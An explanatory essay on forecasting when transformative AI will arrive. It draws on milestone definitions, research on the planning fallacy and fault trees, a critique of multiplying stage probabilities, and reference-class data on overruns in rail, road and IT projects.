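# Estimating the Time to Transformative AI When the Remaining Obstacles Are Unknown

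## What is being estimated, and what counts as an unseen obstacle

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines, matter to anyone whose plans take more than a year or two to produce results. Forecasters base them on surveys of AI researchers, trends in computing power and test scores, and models of how AI companies do research. With any of these methods, a forecaster can list today's obstacles and guess how long each will take to clear, but some of the delay will come from obstacles nobody has listed. Builders, fusion physicists and makers of self-driving cars have had the same difficulty, and their records give some idea of how much extra time to allow. However, AI progressed faster in 2025 and 2026 than most forecasts had predicted, which suggests allowing less.

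Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI while setting priorities for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His short definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves a lot to judgment, he added a longer definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the jobs that made up most of the world's full-time employment, or over half its wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or it could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that is powerful enough to drive the transition directly. The term is looser than "artificial general intelligence"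 (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. For example, AI that enormously sped up a few important sciences might qualify as transformative even if it were useless at everything else.

The definition still sets a very high threshold. Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, found that most people who encountered the definition pictured something much too small. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the changes that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

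### From automated coding to a changed economy

Few forecasters try to date that transition directly. They pick a milestone that is easier to check, and the choice can change the answer considerably. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date to economic deployment, which takes time after the capability exists. Deployment probably explains less of the 69-year gap than it seems to, and much of the gap looks like an effect of wording. The labour question, as the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives it, was when all occupations would become fully *automatable*, and machines that outperform people at every task would already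 more or less meet that condition.

Automated coding is usually the earliest milestone. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has used two versions of it. An AI company has an "automated coder" once it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used in April 2025, is more demanding. It is an AI that, working alone, matches a coding staff 30 times as large as the company's, in which everyone is as good as the company's best engineer and works 30 times as fast.

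Automating AI research requires automating research taste as well as coding. Research taste is the skill of choosing experiments that are worth the computing time and drawing the right lessons from them. The usual milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

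Even the word "automated" needs a threshold, and Ajeya Cotra's *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026) offers three. A field reaches *adequacy* when AIs working without people can make any progress, however slow. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, as in chess. In April 2026 Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The same forecast could therefore put the automation of AI research about two years away or about five, depending on the threshold.

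AI that is better than experts at all desk work is a broader achievement, and forecasters set different thresholds for it. Lifland and colleagues require AI that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a product on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk occupation, and that costs at most five times as much as the human labour.

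Change across the whole economy is further off still, though how much further is disputed. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Builds AI*, report on a July 2025 workshop where some participants found it self-evident that AI able to do AI research could do most other things. Others expected each new industry to require costly data collection or slow rounds of physical trial and error. Cotra is closer to the first group. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she expects such systems to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so the main remaining task would be building enough robots. There is some evidence for the slower view. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, an expensive and carefully built test of realistic job tasks, while the effect on the economy stayed muted. Arvind Narayanan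 (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The economic effect could still grow quickly later, but estimating when AI will become a superhuman AI researcher is not enough to date transformative AI.

### Visible and unseen obstacles

Suppose a household is replacing its kitchen. The builder's plan includes the cabinets, the plumbing and two days for the electrician, and it totals six weeks. Each item on the plan is a visible obstacle, meaning something the planner can already name and must overcome before the kitchen works.

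Then the builder lifts the floor and finds the neighbours' drain, which isn't on any drawing of the house and which nobody had thought of, and work stops for a month. The electrician discovers that the old wiring crumbles when touched and needs three weeks to deal with it. Finally, the family switches on the new electric hob and the main fuse blows, because the supply to the house is too weak. The old gas cooker could never have revealed this problem, and they could discover it only after finishing everything else.

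The drain and the fuse are unseen obstacles, meaning things that will delay the milestone but are on nobody's list today, or are listed only under "other". The wiring is not one, because the electrician was in the plan from the start and the builder underestimated the job. A planner can fix that kind of mistake by correcting the item, perhaps by asking how long rewiring usually takes. The drain and the fuse have no item to correct, so the planner can only add an allowance, which is time or probability set aside for delays nobody has named yet. In practice, a record of past kitchens will show one total overrun with all these causes mixed together. Anyone who corrects every item by that total and then adds an allowance has probably counted some of the delay twice.

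AI research has possible examples of each kind. The workshop that Toner and colleagues describe named several visible ones, including shortages of computing power and "messy" tasks whose success is hard to measure. Any of these could turn out far worse than people assume. The report also describes an "expanding pie," in which AI takes over part of the research and people then find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. If AI research works this way, the blown fuse problem would keep recurring, and a complete list of today's obstacles would give too early a date, even if someone had estimated each item carefully.

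Whether an obstacle counts depends on the milestone. A lack of data about how hospitals run might delay change across the economy by years without delaying the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher.

Surprises can also bring the date forward. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. Their estimate had a probability of less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model from three months earlier. A forecast that allows only for surprises that cause delays will therefore tend to predict too late a date.

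### Why the dates are lopsided

A forecast of this kind is best expressed as a spread of dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone will have arrived. An 80% interval runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance. Neither has to be close to the single most likely year. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, shows this with an early-2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that the milestone would have arrived by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

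That long stretch on the late side needs no special pessimism. Suppose 12 units of progress remain, on whatever scale, and the forecaster expects 2 units a year. The time left is distance divided by speed:

12 ÷ 2 = 6 years

The speed could be wrong by 1 unit a year in either direction. At 3 units a year the milestone arrives in 4 years, and at 1 unit a year it takes 12. An error of the same size can therefore shorten the wait by 2 years or lengthen it by 6. If both speeds are equally likely, the average wait is 8 years, which is longer than the 6 years calculated from the average speed.

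Changes in speed have the same effect. At a starting pace of 2 units a year, the 12 units take a little under five years if the pace grows by 10% each year, and about nine and a half if it shrinks by 10% each year. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, warns that when forecasting an exponential, small differences in acceleration can lead to dramatic differences in dates.

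The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, is a common way to represent such a spread. It suits errors that multiply ("this might take three times as long") better than errors that add ("this might take three years more"). If the median wait is 6 years and the factor is 3, the 80% interval runs from 6 ÷ 3 = 2 years to 6 × 3 = 18 years, and the chance of waiting more than 30 years is about 3%. A bell curve for the waiting time itself, with the same median and the same upper end of the interval, would put that chance at about 0.5%. It would also put about a quarter of its probability on dates that have already passed, which is one reason not to use bell curves for waiting times.

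A distribution has a fat tail when extreme outcomes are far more common than a bell curve would suggest. Some forecasters think even the lognormal's tail is too thin for AI. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, about 12 years from when he wrote, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His early limit is the median divided by 4, and his late limit is the median multiplied by about 8. On a lognormal curve, those two factors would be equal.

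The width can come from the outside view, which bases a forecast on how similar cases turned out. The builder who added up tasks to reach six weeks was instead taking the inside view, which works from the details of the case. An outside view of the same job would start from how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Those totals include the delays from hidden drains and blown fuses, so the forecast accounts for unseen obstacles without anyone having to name them. The weak point of this method is the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar enough. That choice is easy for kitchens but much harder for a technology that may help to build its own successor, and people who agree on the method still disagree about which cases to use.

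### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Several well-known forecasters published or revised their dates in November 2026. The AI Futures Project published an update, and Mowshowitz responded to it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a personal forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later he hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The table lists their dates alongside two from earlier in the year.

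| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows development | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
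| Ord, for Forethought (early 2026) | Transformative AI | Median 2038 |
| Erdil, as reported by Patel | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute (spring 2026) | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals at desk work | Median 2050 |

These rows measure different things, so the range from 2027 to 2050 overstates how far apart people are. Erdil and Kokotajlo have both estimated the probability that an intelligence explosion (AI research feeding on itself) will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil says about 20% and Kokotajlo says more than 50%. That is a real disagreement, though Patel reports that both agree the difference is not huge.

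The panel's median of 2050 needs a correction in the other direction. It is conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists, and the experts gave that an 80% chance. Without that condition, a rough interpolation between 2050 and the panel's 75% date of 2065 puts the even-odds year in the late 2050s.

Once the milestones are sorted out, forecasters still disagree partly about evidence, such as how much AI-run research will speed up further AI research. They also disagree about obstacles that nobody can yet identify. Toner and colleagues found that people who expected fast progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain away evidence against their view. When no major bottleneck has shown up, they write, it is hard to tell whether none exists or whether the bottlenecks "have not yet begun to bite". Two forecasters could agree on how long every visible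 obstacle will take and still differ by a decade because they allow different amounts of time for unseen ones.

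## Listing the obstacles you can see

An allowance for unseen obstacles is useful only when added to a good list of visible ones. If the list is careless, the allowance also has to cover obstacles that another hour of thought would have turned up, and nobody can tell how large it should be.

### Making the list

It helps to work backwards from the milestone. The forecaster asks what would have to be true just before it, then asks the same of each answer until the answers describe the world today. A forecaster who works forwards from current research can easily stop at the problems researchers are already tackling and miss others, such as the need to build robots. Checking the list against a set of headings can reveal some of these gaps. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (Andersson Lipcsey, 2023) sorts the bottlenecks to rapid AI adoption into supply chains, regulation,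 technology and knowledge, where "knowledge" includes shortages of both new ideas and retrained workers.

Each obstacle then needs a test for when someone has overcome it. "Robots become good enough" is not a test, because two people could watch the same robot and disagree about whether it is good enough. The table shows a short list of obstacles to AI that does most paid work more cheaply than people do, with invented durations.

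| Obstacle | Test | Has to wait for | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk jobs | AI passes the same probation as human recruits in 50 occupations | Nothing | 3 |
| Running costs | An hour's worth of human work costs less than $25 | Desk jobs | 1 |
| Robots | A robot cleans 100 kitchens it has never seen, without help | Nothing | 5 |
| Construction | Enough chips, power stations and robots exist to cover most working hours | Running costs and robots | 4 |

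The durations add up to 13 years, but the milestone is 9 years away because work on robots can proceed alongside work on desk jobs. Desk jobs and running costs together take 4 years, robots take 5, and construction takes another 4 once both are finished. Solving robotics three years early would save only one year, since construction still couldn't start until running costs had fallen.

Working on obstacles in parallel saves less time when it is uncertain how long each will take. Suppose work on two obstacles starts at the same time, and each is independently equally likely to take 2 years or 6. Each takes 4 years on average, but both finish in 2 years only a quarter of the time, so the average wait for both is 5 years. With ten such obstacles, the wait is almost always 6 years.

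It also helps to record what happens if an item fails its test. If nobody can build enough power stations, the milestone has to wait. If an hour of AI work costs $30 instead of $25, AI would probably still take over much paid work, but somewhat later or in fewer jobs. Items like this affect the date but aren't strictly necessary.

### What people leave out

People planning a job mostly think about what they will do and rarely about what might go wrong. This leads to the planning fallacy, in which people confidently expect their own project to go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured the fallacy in experiments on students.

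Researchers phoned 37 psychology students who were finishing honours theses and asked when each would hand in. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, and their estimates assuming everything went as poorly as it possibly could averaged 48.6 days. They took 55.5 days on average, a slip factor (actual duration divided by planned duration) of about 1.6 relative to their best estimates. Only 30% met their best estimate, and fewer than half met their worst-case date. These averages understate the delays because they leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

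The students seem to have believed the dates they predicted. In another experiment, students were on average 74% sure of finishing a piece of coursework by the time they predicted, and 37% of them did. Buehler and colleagues then asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's remarks described the plan and 3% mentioned possible problems. The experiment doesn't settle whether thinking more about problems would have produced better dates. The researchers found no link between what students thought about and how accurate they were, but with so few remarks about problems, they could hardly have detected one.

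A further experiment tested ways to correct the bias, using a one-hour computer exercise that 123 students had to complete within one or two weeks. Students who received no special instructions predicted, on average, that they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Asking others to recall when they had finished similar assignments made little difference. A third group also had to work out when they would finish if they behaved as usual, and to describe how that might happen. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0. Their individual predictions still missed by an average of 1.9 days, about the same as the other groups', but were no longer mostly too early.

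This matters a great deal for transformative AI, which will arrive only once. Correcting for past delays can improve the median estimate, but it is no reason to narrow the interval around it.

These results carry over only partly to AI forecasting. A student who hands in work late may have put it off, whereas AI companies are racing one another. The results also concern people predicting their own work, while many AI forecasters are predicting someone else's. In the last experiment of the series, observers who predicted when another person would finish guessed too late a date. The planning fallacy is therefore a better reason to distrust an AI company's own schedule than to add years to an outsider's forecast.

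### Out of sight, out of mind

Even people who know that a list is incomplete tend to underestimate how much is missing. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they published in 1978 that used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that will not start. The full version had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

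Other students received a tree with three of the named branches removed. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the remaining categories probably did not cover everything. If the students had fully noticed the gap, they would have moved the missing branches' share of the failures to "other". The researchers later repeated the experiment with car mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

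| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | "Other" in the full tree | What "other" should have become | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The students moved only 16% of the missing share to "other" in one case and 28% in the second. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41%. But someone who has repaired cars for 15 years should notice when a diagram leaves out the ignition system.

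The groups were small, and the "correct" figures come from other people's estimates using the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. Unlike in forecasting, the answers also had to add up to 100, so anything people forgot made the remaining branches look bigger. In a follow-up study that was closer to forecasting, people who saw a shortened tree also judged that the car was less likely to fail to start.

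The basic result seems to have held up. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, take it as given that "other" receives too little probability and test three explanations: the missing causes do not come to mind (availability), it is unclear which problems belong in which branch (ambiguity), and people may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). Someone reading an expert's list of obstacles to transformative AI could make any of these mistakes.

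How a forecaster divides the list also matters. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978, reprinted in 2012) found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. A forecaster who splits computing into chips, memory, electricity and cooling, but leaves regulation as one line, will probably give computing too much weight.

The missing branches in these experiments were all known problems, such as a car's ignition, rather than unseen obstacles in the strict sense. A second person checking the diagram would probably have restored the ignition. Several people can likewise write separate lists of obstacles to AI and then merge them, but this will recover only obstacles that somebody knows about. If people put too little under "other" even when the ignition system is missing, they will probably also put too little there for obstacles nobody has thought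 of.

### Breaking a task into parts

If people forget parts of a task, asking them to list the parts should help. Kruger and Evans tested this in 2004. In one experiment, they asked people how many days their Christmas shopping would take. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates than those who answered directly, as Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas describe in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*. Moher writes in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions* that breaking tasks into steps in this way also reduced the planning fallacy.

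Later work suggests that the benefit depends on which parts people list. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students how long they would need to format a dictionary entry to match a printed copy. Students gave shorter estimates when the question mentioned adding italics and bold type, which are quick, than when it mentioned no parts. They gave the longest estimates when it mentioned special phonetic symbols, which are slow, though these were not reliably longer than with no parts mentioned. In a second task, getting ready for a date, students gave longer estimates when the question mentioned an early step (taking off jogging clothes) than a late one (putting on the chosen outfit). Mentioning steps that people would have thought of anyway made no difference.

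Other results are mixed. In *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, Huang (2021) had online workers break down a to-do list and found that this did not reduce the planning fallacy. A research poster by Carney (2023) found that breaking tasks down lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was a matter of chance. If this result holds up, it would be bad news for AI forecasting, where much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how hard the remaining problems are.

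A longer list of obstacles doesn't necessarily make a forecast safer. A forecaster who adds ten easy obstacles could feel thorough and yet predict an earlier date. The most useful additions are obstacles that take a long time to overcome and that people tend to forget.

### When every item becomes a hurdle

A list can also make a forecast too pessimistic. This happens most easily when the forecaster gives each item a probability and multiplies them.

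The best-known example for AI is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI, and Ari Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. The contest was about AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean AI already deployed at scale by 2043. They listed ten things that would have to happen and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

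| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns new tasks faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
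| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The contest's judges put the chance between roughly 10% and 45%. Ord's more recent median estimate for transformative AI is 2038, which implies a chance above 50%, though his definition is slightly different.

No single row looks unreasonable, which is part of the difficulty. If ten steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of about 79% for the product to reach 10%, and about 93% for it to reach 50%. Few people are comfortable assigning 93% to each of ten steps toward a technology that does not exist yet.

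Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had objected to this style of argument seven years earlier in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. It discusses an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* states the objection more carefully. It grants that a low probability may have been reasonable in advance, but argues that Silver should have expected Trump's chances at the later stages to look much better if he passed the earlier ones.

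Yudkowsky describes three mistakes that tend to occur together:

- People fail to assume, when they judge a later stage, that all the earlier ones went well. Even those who try usually do not change their minds enough.
- They overlook other routes to the same outcome, so they treat optional stages as necessary.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

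Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and they invite readers to substitute their own numbers. As for other routes to transformative AI, they reply that their steps are generic and assume no particular algorithm or design. They acknowledge only one strong assumption, that the AI will run on ordinary transistors made in expensive factories. They also say that their estimates take the earlier steps into account. For example, their 46% for chips and power would be much lower if they hadn't assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded. The same assumption led them to give war and regulation higher probabilities, since governments would react strongly to computers that could take over most jobs.

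The method itself is defensible, because multiplying probabilities in this way is correct if each one properly assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Jeff Kaufman responded that two examples were too few to establish a fallacy, and that businesses routinely estimate sales by multiplying the shares of customers who get through each stage. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. The sales example is weaker support than it looks, though, because a shop can count how many people who filled a basket went on to pay, while there are no past cases of human-level AI from which to count how often cheap robots followed.

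The reply about conditioning is fairly convincing for chips, but less so for the last five rows, which together cut the total by 62%. Once the first five steps have happened, the AI, the robots and the chips all exist, so a war has little left to derail. A footnote in the paper partly addresses this by suggesting that some rows make more sense in a different order, with chip production estimated on the assumption that nothing derails it. Even removing all five rows raises the answer only from 0.4% to about 1%.

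The reply about other routes is the weak one. Several of the first five steps are matters of degree, and doing well on one can make up for doing badly on another, as the 16% for running costs shows. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve at most a hundredfold within 15 years. The 16% therefore rests mainly on the chance that AI will need far less computing than a brain. Better algorithms would reduce that need, and also the number of chips and power stations to be built. Very capable AI might likewise manage with clumsier robots, or design better ones. The table also has no row for lucky events that bring the date forward, so these count only if the forecaster remembers to raise some other number.

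### Steps that succeed or fail together

How much difference can this make? Take ten steps with a 60% chance each, which is close to the average in the 2043 estimate. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

Now suppose that there are two kinds of world, equally likely, and nobody knows which is the real one. In the easy world, AI turns out to be good at removing the obstacles to its own progress, and each step has a 90% chance. In the hard world each step has a 30% chance. Someone asked about any single step should still say 60%, because that is the average of 90% and 30%. But the chance that all ten succeed is now:

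½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 17%

Almost all of that comes from the easy world. The answer is nearly 30 times higher, although the ten individual estimates have not changed.

The same example shows how to take success at the earlier steps into account. The first step has a 60% chance. If it succeeds, the easy world becomes more likely, and the chance for the second step rises to 75%. After two successes the next step has an 84% chance, and after three it has 88%. Multiplying the chances for all the steps gives the correct 17%. Someone who writes 60% in every row may believe that each figure takes the earlier steps into account, but they haven't raised the later figures to reflect the successes they are assuming. Silver's 50% at every stage looks like the same mistake.

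Some links between steps work the other way. If progress in AI makes war or strict regulation more likely, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected, success at the early steps should lower the probabilities of the later ones. A forecaster has to consider how each pair of steps is linked, and cannot assume that correcting for the links will always raise the overall probability.

With a list of any length, it is easier to describe two or three kinds of world first and then estimate the steps separately within each. This also shows that the probability of the easy world affects the answer more than any single step does, though an ordinary list of obstacles leaves it out. If that probability is 20% instead of 50%, the chance of all ten steps succeeding falls from 17% to about 7%.

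## Correcting for overruns with data from large projects

A forecaster who works from a list of obstacles is taking the inside view, even if they handle the probabilities correctly. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people who forecast this way neglect how similar efforts turned out, and that this may be the biggest source of error in forecasting. Their work led to reference-class forecasting, which corrects an estimate using the distribution of errors in similar past cases. Several governments now use it for transport projects, and researchers have collected data on overruns in thousands of railway, road and computer system projects to calculate these corrections.

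### How the method works

*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long the job would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. A colleague then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum. The expert had known about the other teams when he wrote down his own estimate, but hadn't thought to use that knowledge.

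Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects overrun, turned the idea into a procedure. The planner first chooses a class of finished projects, broad enough to contain a useful number of cases and narrow enough that they resemble the new one. The planner then calculates each project's overrun and plots the share of projects at or below each figure. Among the 172 roads in Flyvbjerg's data, 80% went over budget by 32% or less. The planner decides how much risk of an overrun is acceptable and reads the matching correction off the plot. For a new road, accepting a 20% risk means adding 32% to the budget, while accepting a 50% risk means adding 15%. The lower figure suits a government that pays for many roads and can offset one against another.

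Consultants first used these corrections in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The rail corrections, based on 46 earlier projects, added 40% to the base cost for a 50% chance of staying within budget and 57% for an 80% chance, which gave totals of £357 million and £400 million. The promoter's allowance was therefore too small even for a 50% chance. The consultants thought their figures might also be too low, because the tram was at an earlier stage than the projects in the data.

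### A worked example for dates

The same steps work for schedules. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, compiled the figures for the UK Department for Transport. They measured time from the approval of the full business case, when the government decides to build, to the actual opening. Among 133 rail projects the median delay was 20% of the planned duration, and the 80th percentile was 61%. Suppose a new line is due to open 10 years after approval:

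50th percentile: 10 × 1.20 = 12 years

80th percentile: 10 × 1.61 = 16.1 years

The line has a 50% chance of opening within 12 years and a 20% chance of taking more than 16. An 80% interval would extend beyond 16 years, because it ends at the 90th percentile.

The plan also has to be the same kind of estimate as the plans in the reference class. Oxford Global Projects removed contingency from the cost estimates before calculating overruns, so applying their cost corrections to a budget that already includes contingency counts some of the risk twice. Correcting a planned date that contains hidden slack causes a similar double count.

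| Project type | Projects with schedule data | Median delay | 80th percentile delay | Projects with cost data | Median cost overrun | 80th percentile cost overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 20% | 61% | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Roads | 340 | 11% | 57% | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 4% | 40% | 117 | 20% | 62% |
| Buildings | 112 | 5% | 68% | 149 | 13% | 84% |
| IT | 1,318 | 0% | 58% | 5,303 | 0% | 50% |

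The median delays are smaller than the reputation of such projects suggests. At least half of the IT projects finished on time or early. The average IT delay was 28%, even excluding the most extreme 5% of projects at each end, because some projects were very late. Adding the average delay to every plan would therefore make the forecast too late for a typical IT project and far too early for the worst ones.

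The choice of class can matter more than anything else in the calculation. A British planner with a five-year IT project could use all 1,318 cases, which give 5 years at the 50th percentile and 7.9 at the 80th. The 36 British IT projects among them had a median delay of 51% and an 80th percentile of 140%, which give about 7.6 and 12 years. The planner could defend either class, since Oxford Global Projects advises only against using fewer than 20 cases.

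Oxford Global Projects found that estimates made earlier in planning are worse, as expected, but only in the tail. At the outline stage, the median rail delay is still 20%, while the 80th percentile rises from 61% to 78%. They suggest that planners stick close to their first estimate for a typical project, and that big changes of scope affect only a minority. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the rise is exactly 17 percentage points for every type of project except IT, which suggests a single pooled adjustment. The adjustment for the earliest stage is also smaller, which is odd.

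### Money is a poor guide to time

Most of the published research is about cost, and its figures can't safely be used for dates. Cost and delay are almost the same at both percentiles in the rail figures, but they differ in other projects. The data from Oxford Global Projects include 20 orders for trains, which had a median cost overrun of 30%, yet at least 16 of the 20 arrived on time. The British IT projects had a median cost overrun of zero but ran 51% late.

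The best-known figures on IT overruns come from *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011), which analysed 1,471 projects. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six was an extreme case, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of only about 70%. A forecaster who used the 200% cost overrun to adjust a schedule would multiply the planned duration by 3 instead of 1.7.

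*Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012), a study of 1,355 public-sector IT projects, found the same gap. The typical project was on budget and 24% late. Among the 18% with the worst cost overruns, the median project cost 130% more than planned and took 41% longer. But both studies selected their extreme cases by cost overrun. The most delayed sixth of projects would be a different group, with a longer average delay than the sixth with the largest cost overruns. So the 70% and 41% figures measure how late the projects with the largest cost overruns were, and may be a poor guide to how late IT projects can get.

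Some older studies of software measured time directly. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, list several of them:

| Projects | Average cost overrun | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 89 in-house applications, one from each of 89 firms | 10% | 23% |
| 72 systems from 23 organisations | 67% | 22% |
| 32 applications from 5 organisations | 28% | 22% |
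| 106 projects at one company | Not reported | About 100% |

In the first three rows, the average delay hardly changes, while the cost overrun varies nearly sevenfold. Managers may be limiting delays by hiring more people or dropping features. The last row is a reason not to rely on 22%. Projects at the company Little studied took twice as long as estimated on average, and the worst took nearly seven times as long.

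*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, cites work that found an average cost overrun of 96% and an average delay of 45% for dams. The review also gives average delays of 74% for hydroelectric power and 23% for transport. Delays and cost overruns tend to go together. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) reports that each additional year of construction goes with about 4.6 percentage points more cost overrun. But there is no fixed ratio between the two, so a forecaster can't convert data on cost overruns into data on delays.

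### Why a few projects overrun so far

The 2022 study by Flyvbjerg and colleagues covered 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, and found that their cost overruns follow a power law. In a power law, the share of projects with an overrun larger than x shrinks in proportion to a fixed power of x:

share above x ∝ 1 ÷ xᵃ

If a is 1, doubling the overrun halves the share of projects that exceed it. For example, if 10% of projects go over budget by more than 100%, then 5% go over by more than 200% and 2.5% by more than 400%. A bell curve centred on zero that also has 10% of projects above 100% would put only about 0.5% above 200% and fewer than one in a million above 400%.

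When a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. The average of a sample tends to keep rising as researchers add projects, because they eventually include one with a larger overrun than all the others combined. Budzier and Flyvbjerg reported this property for the extreme cases in their public-sector data. It is a good reason to correct a forecast with percentiles, which a single disaster hardly affects.

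Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns behave like this because the parts of an IT system depend on one another. For example, a hospital might replace its patient database with one that stores names differently. The billing software can then no longer match patients to invoices, so programmers rewrite it, but the rewritten version no longer works with the pharmacy's ordering system. Fixing that may cause further faults.

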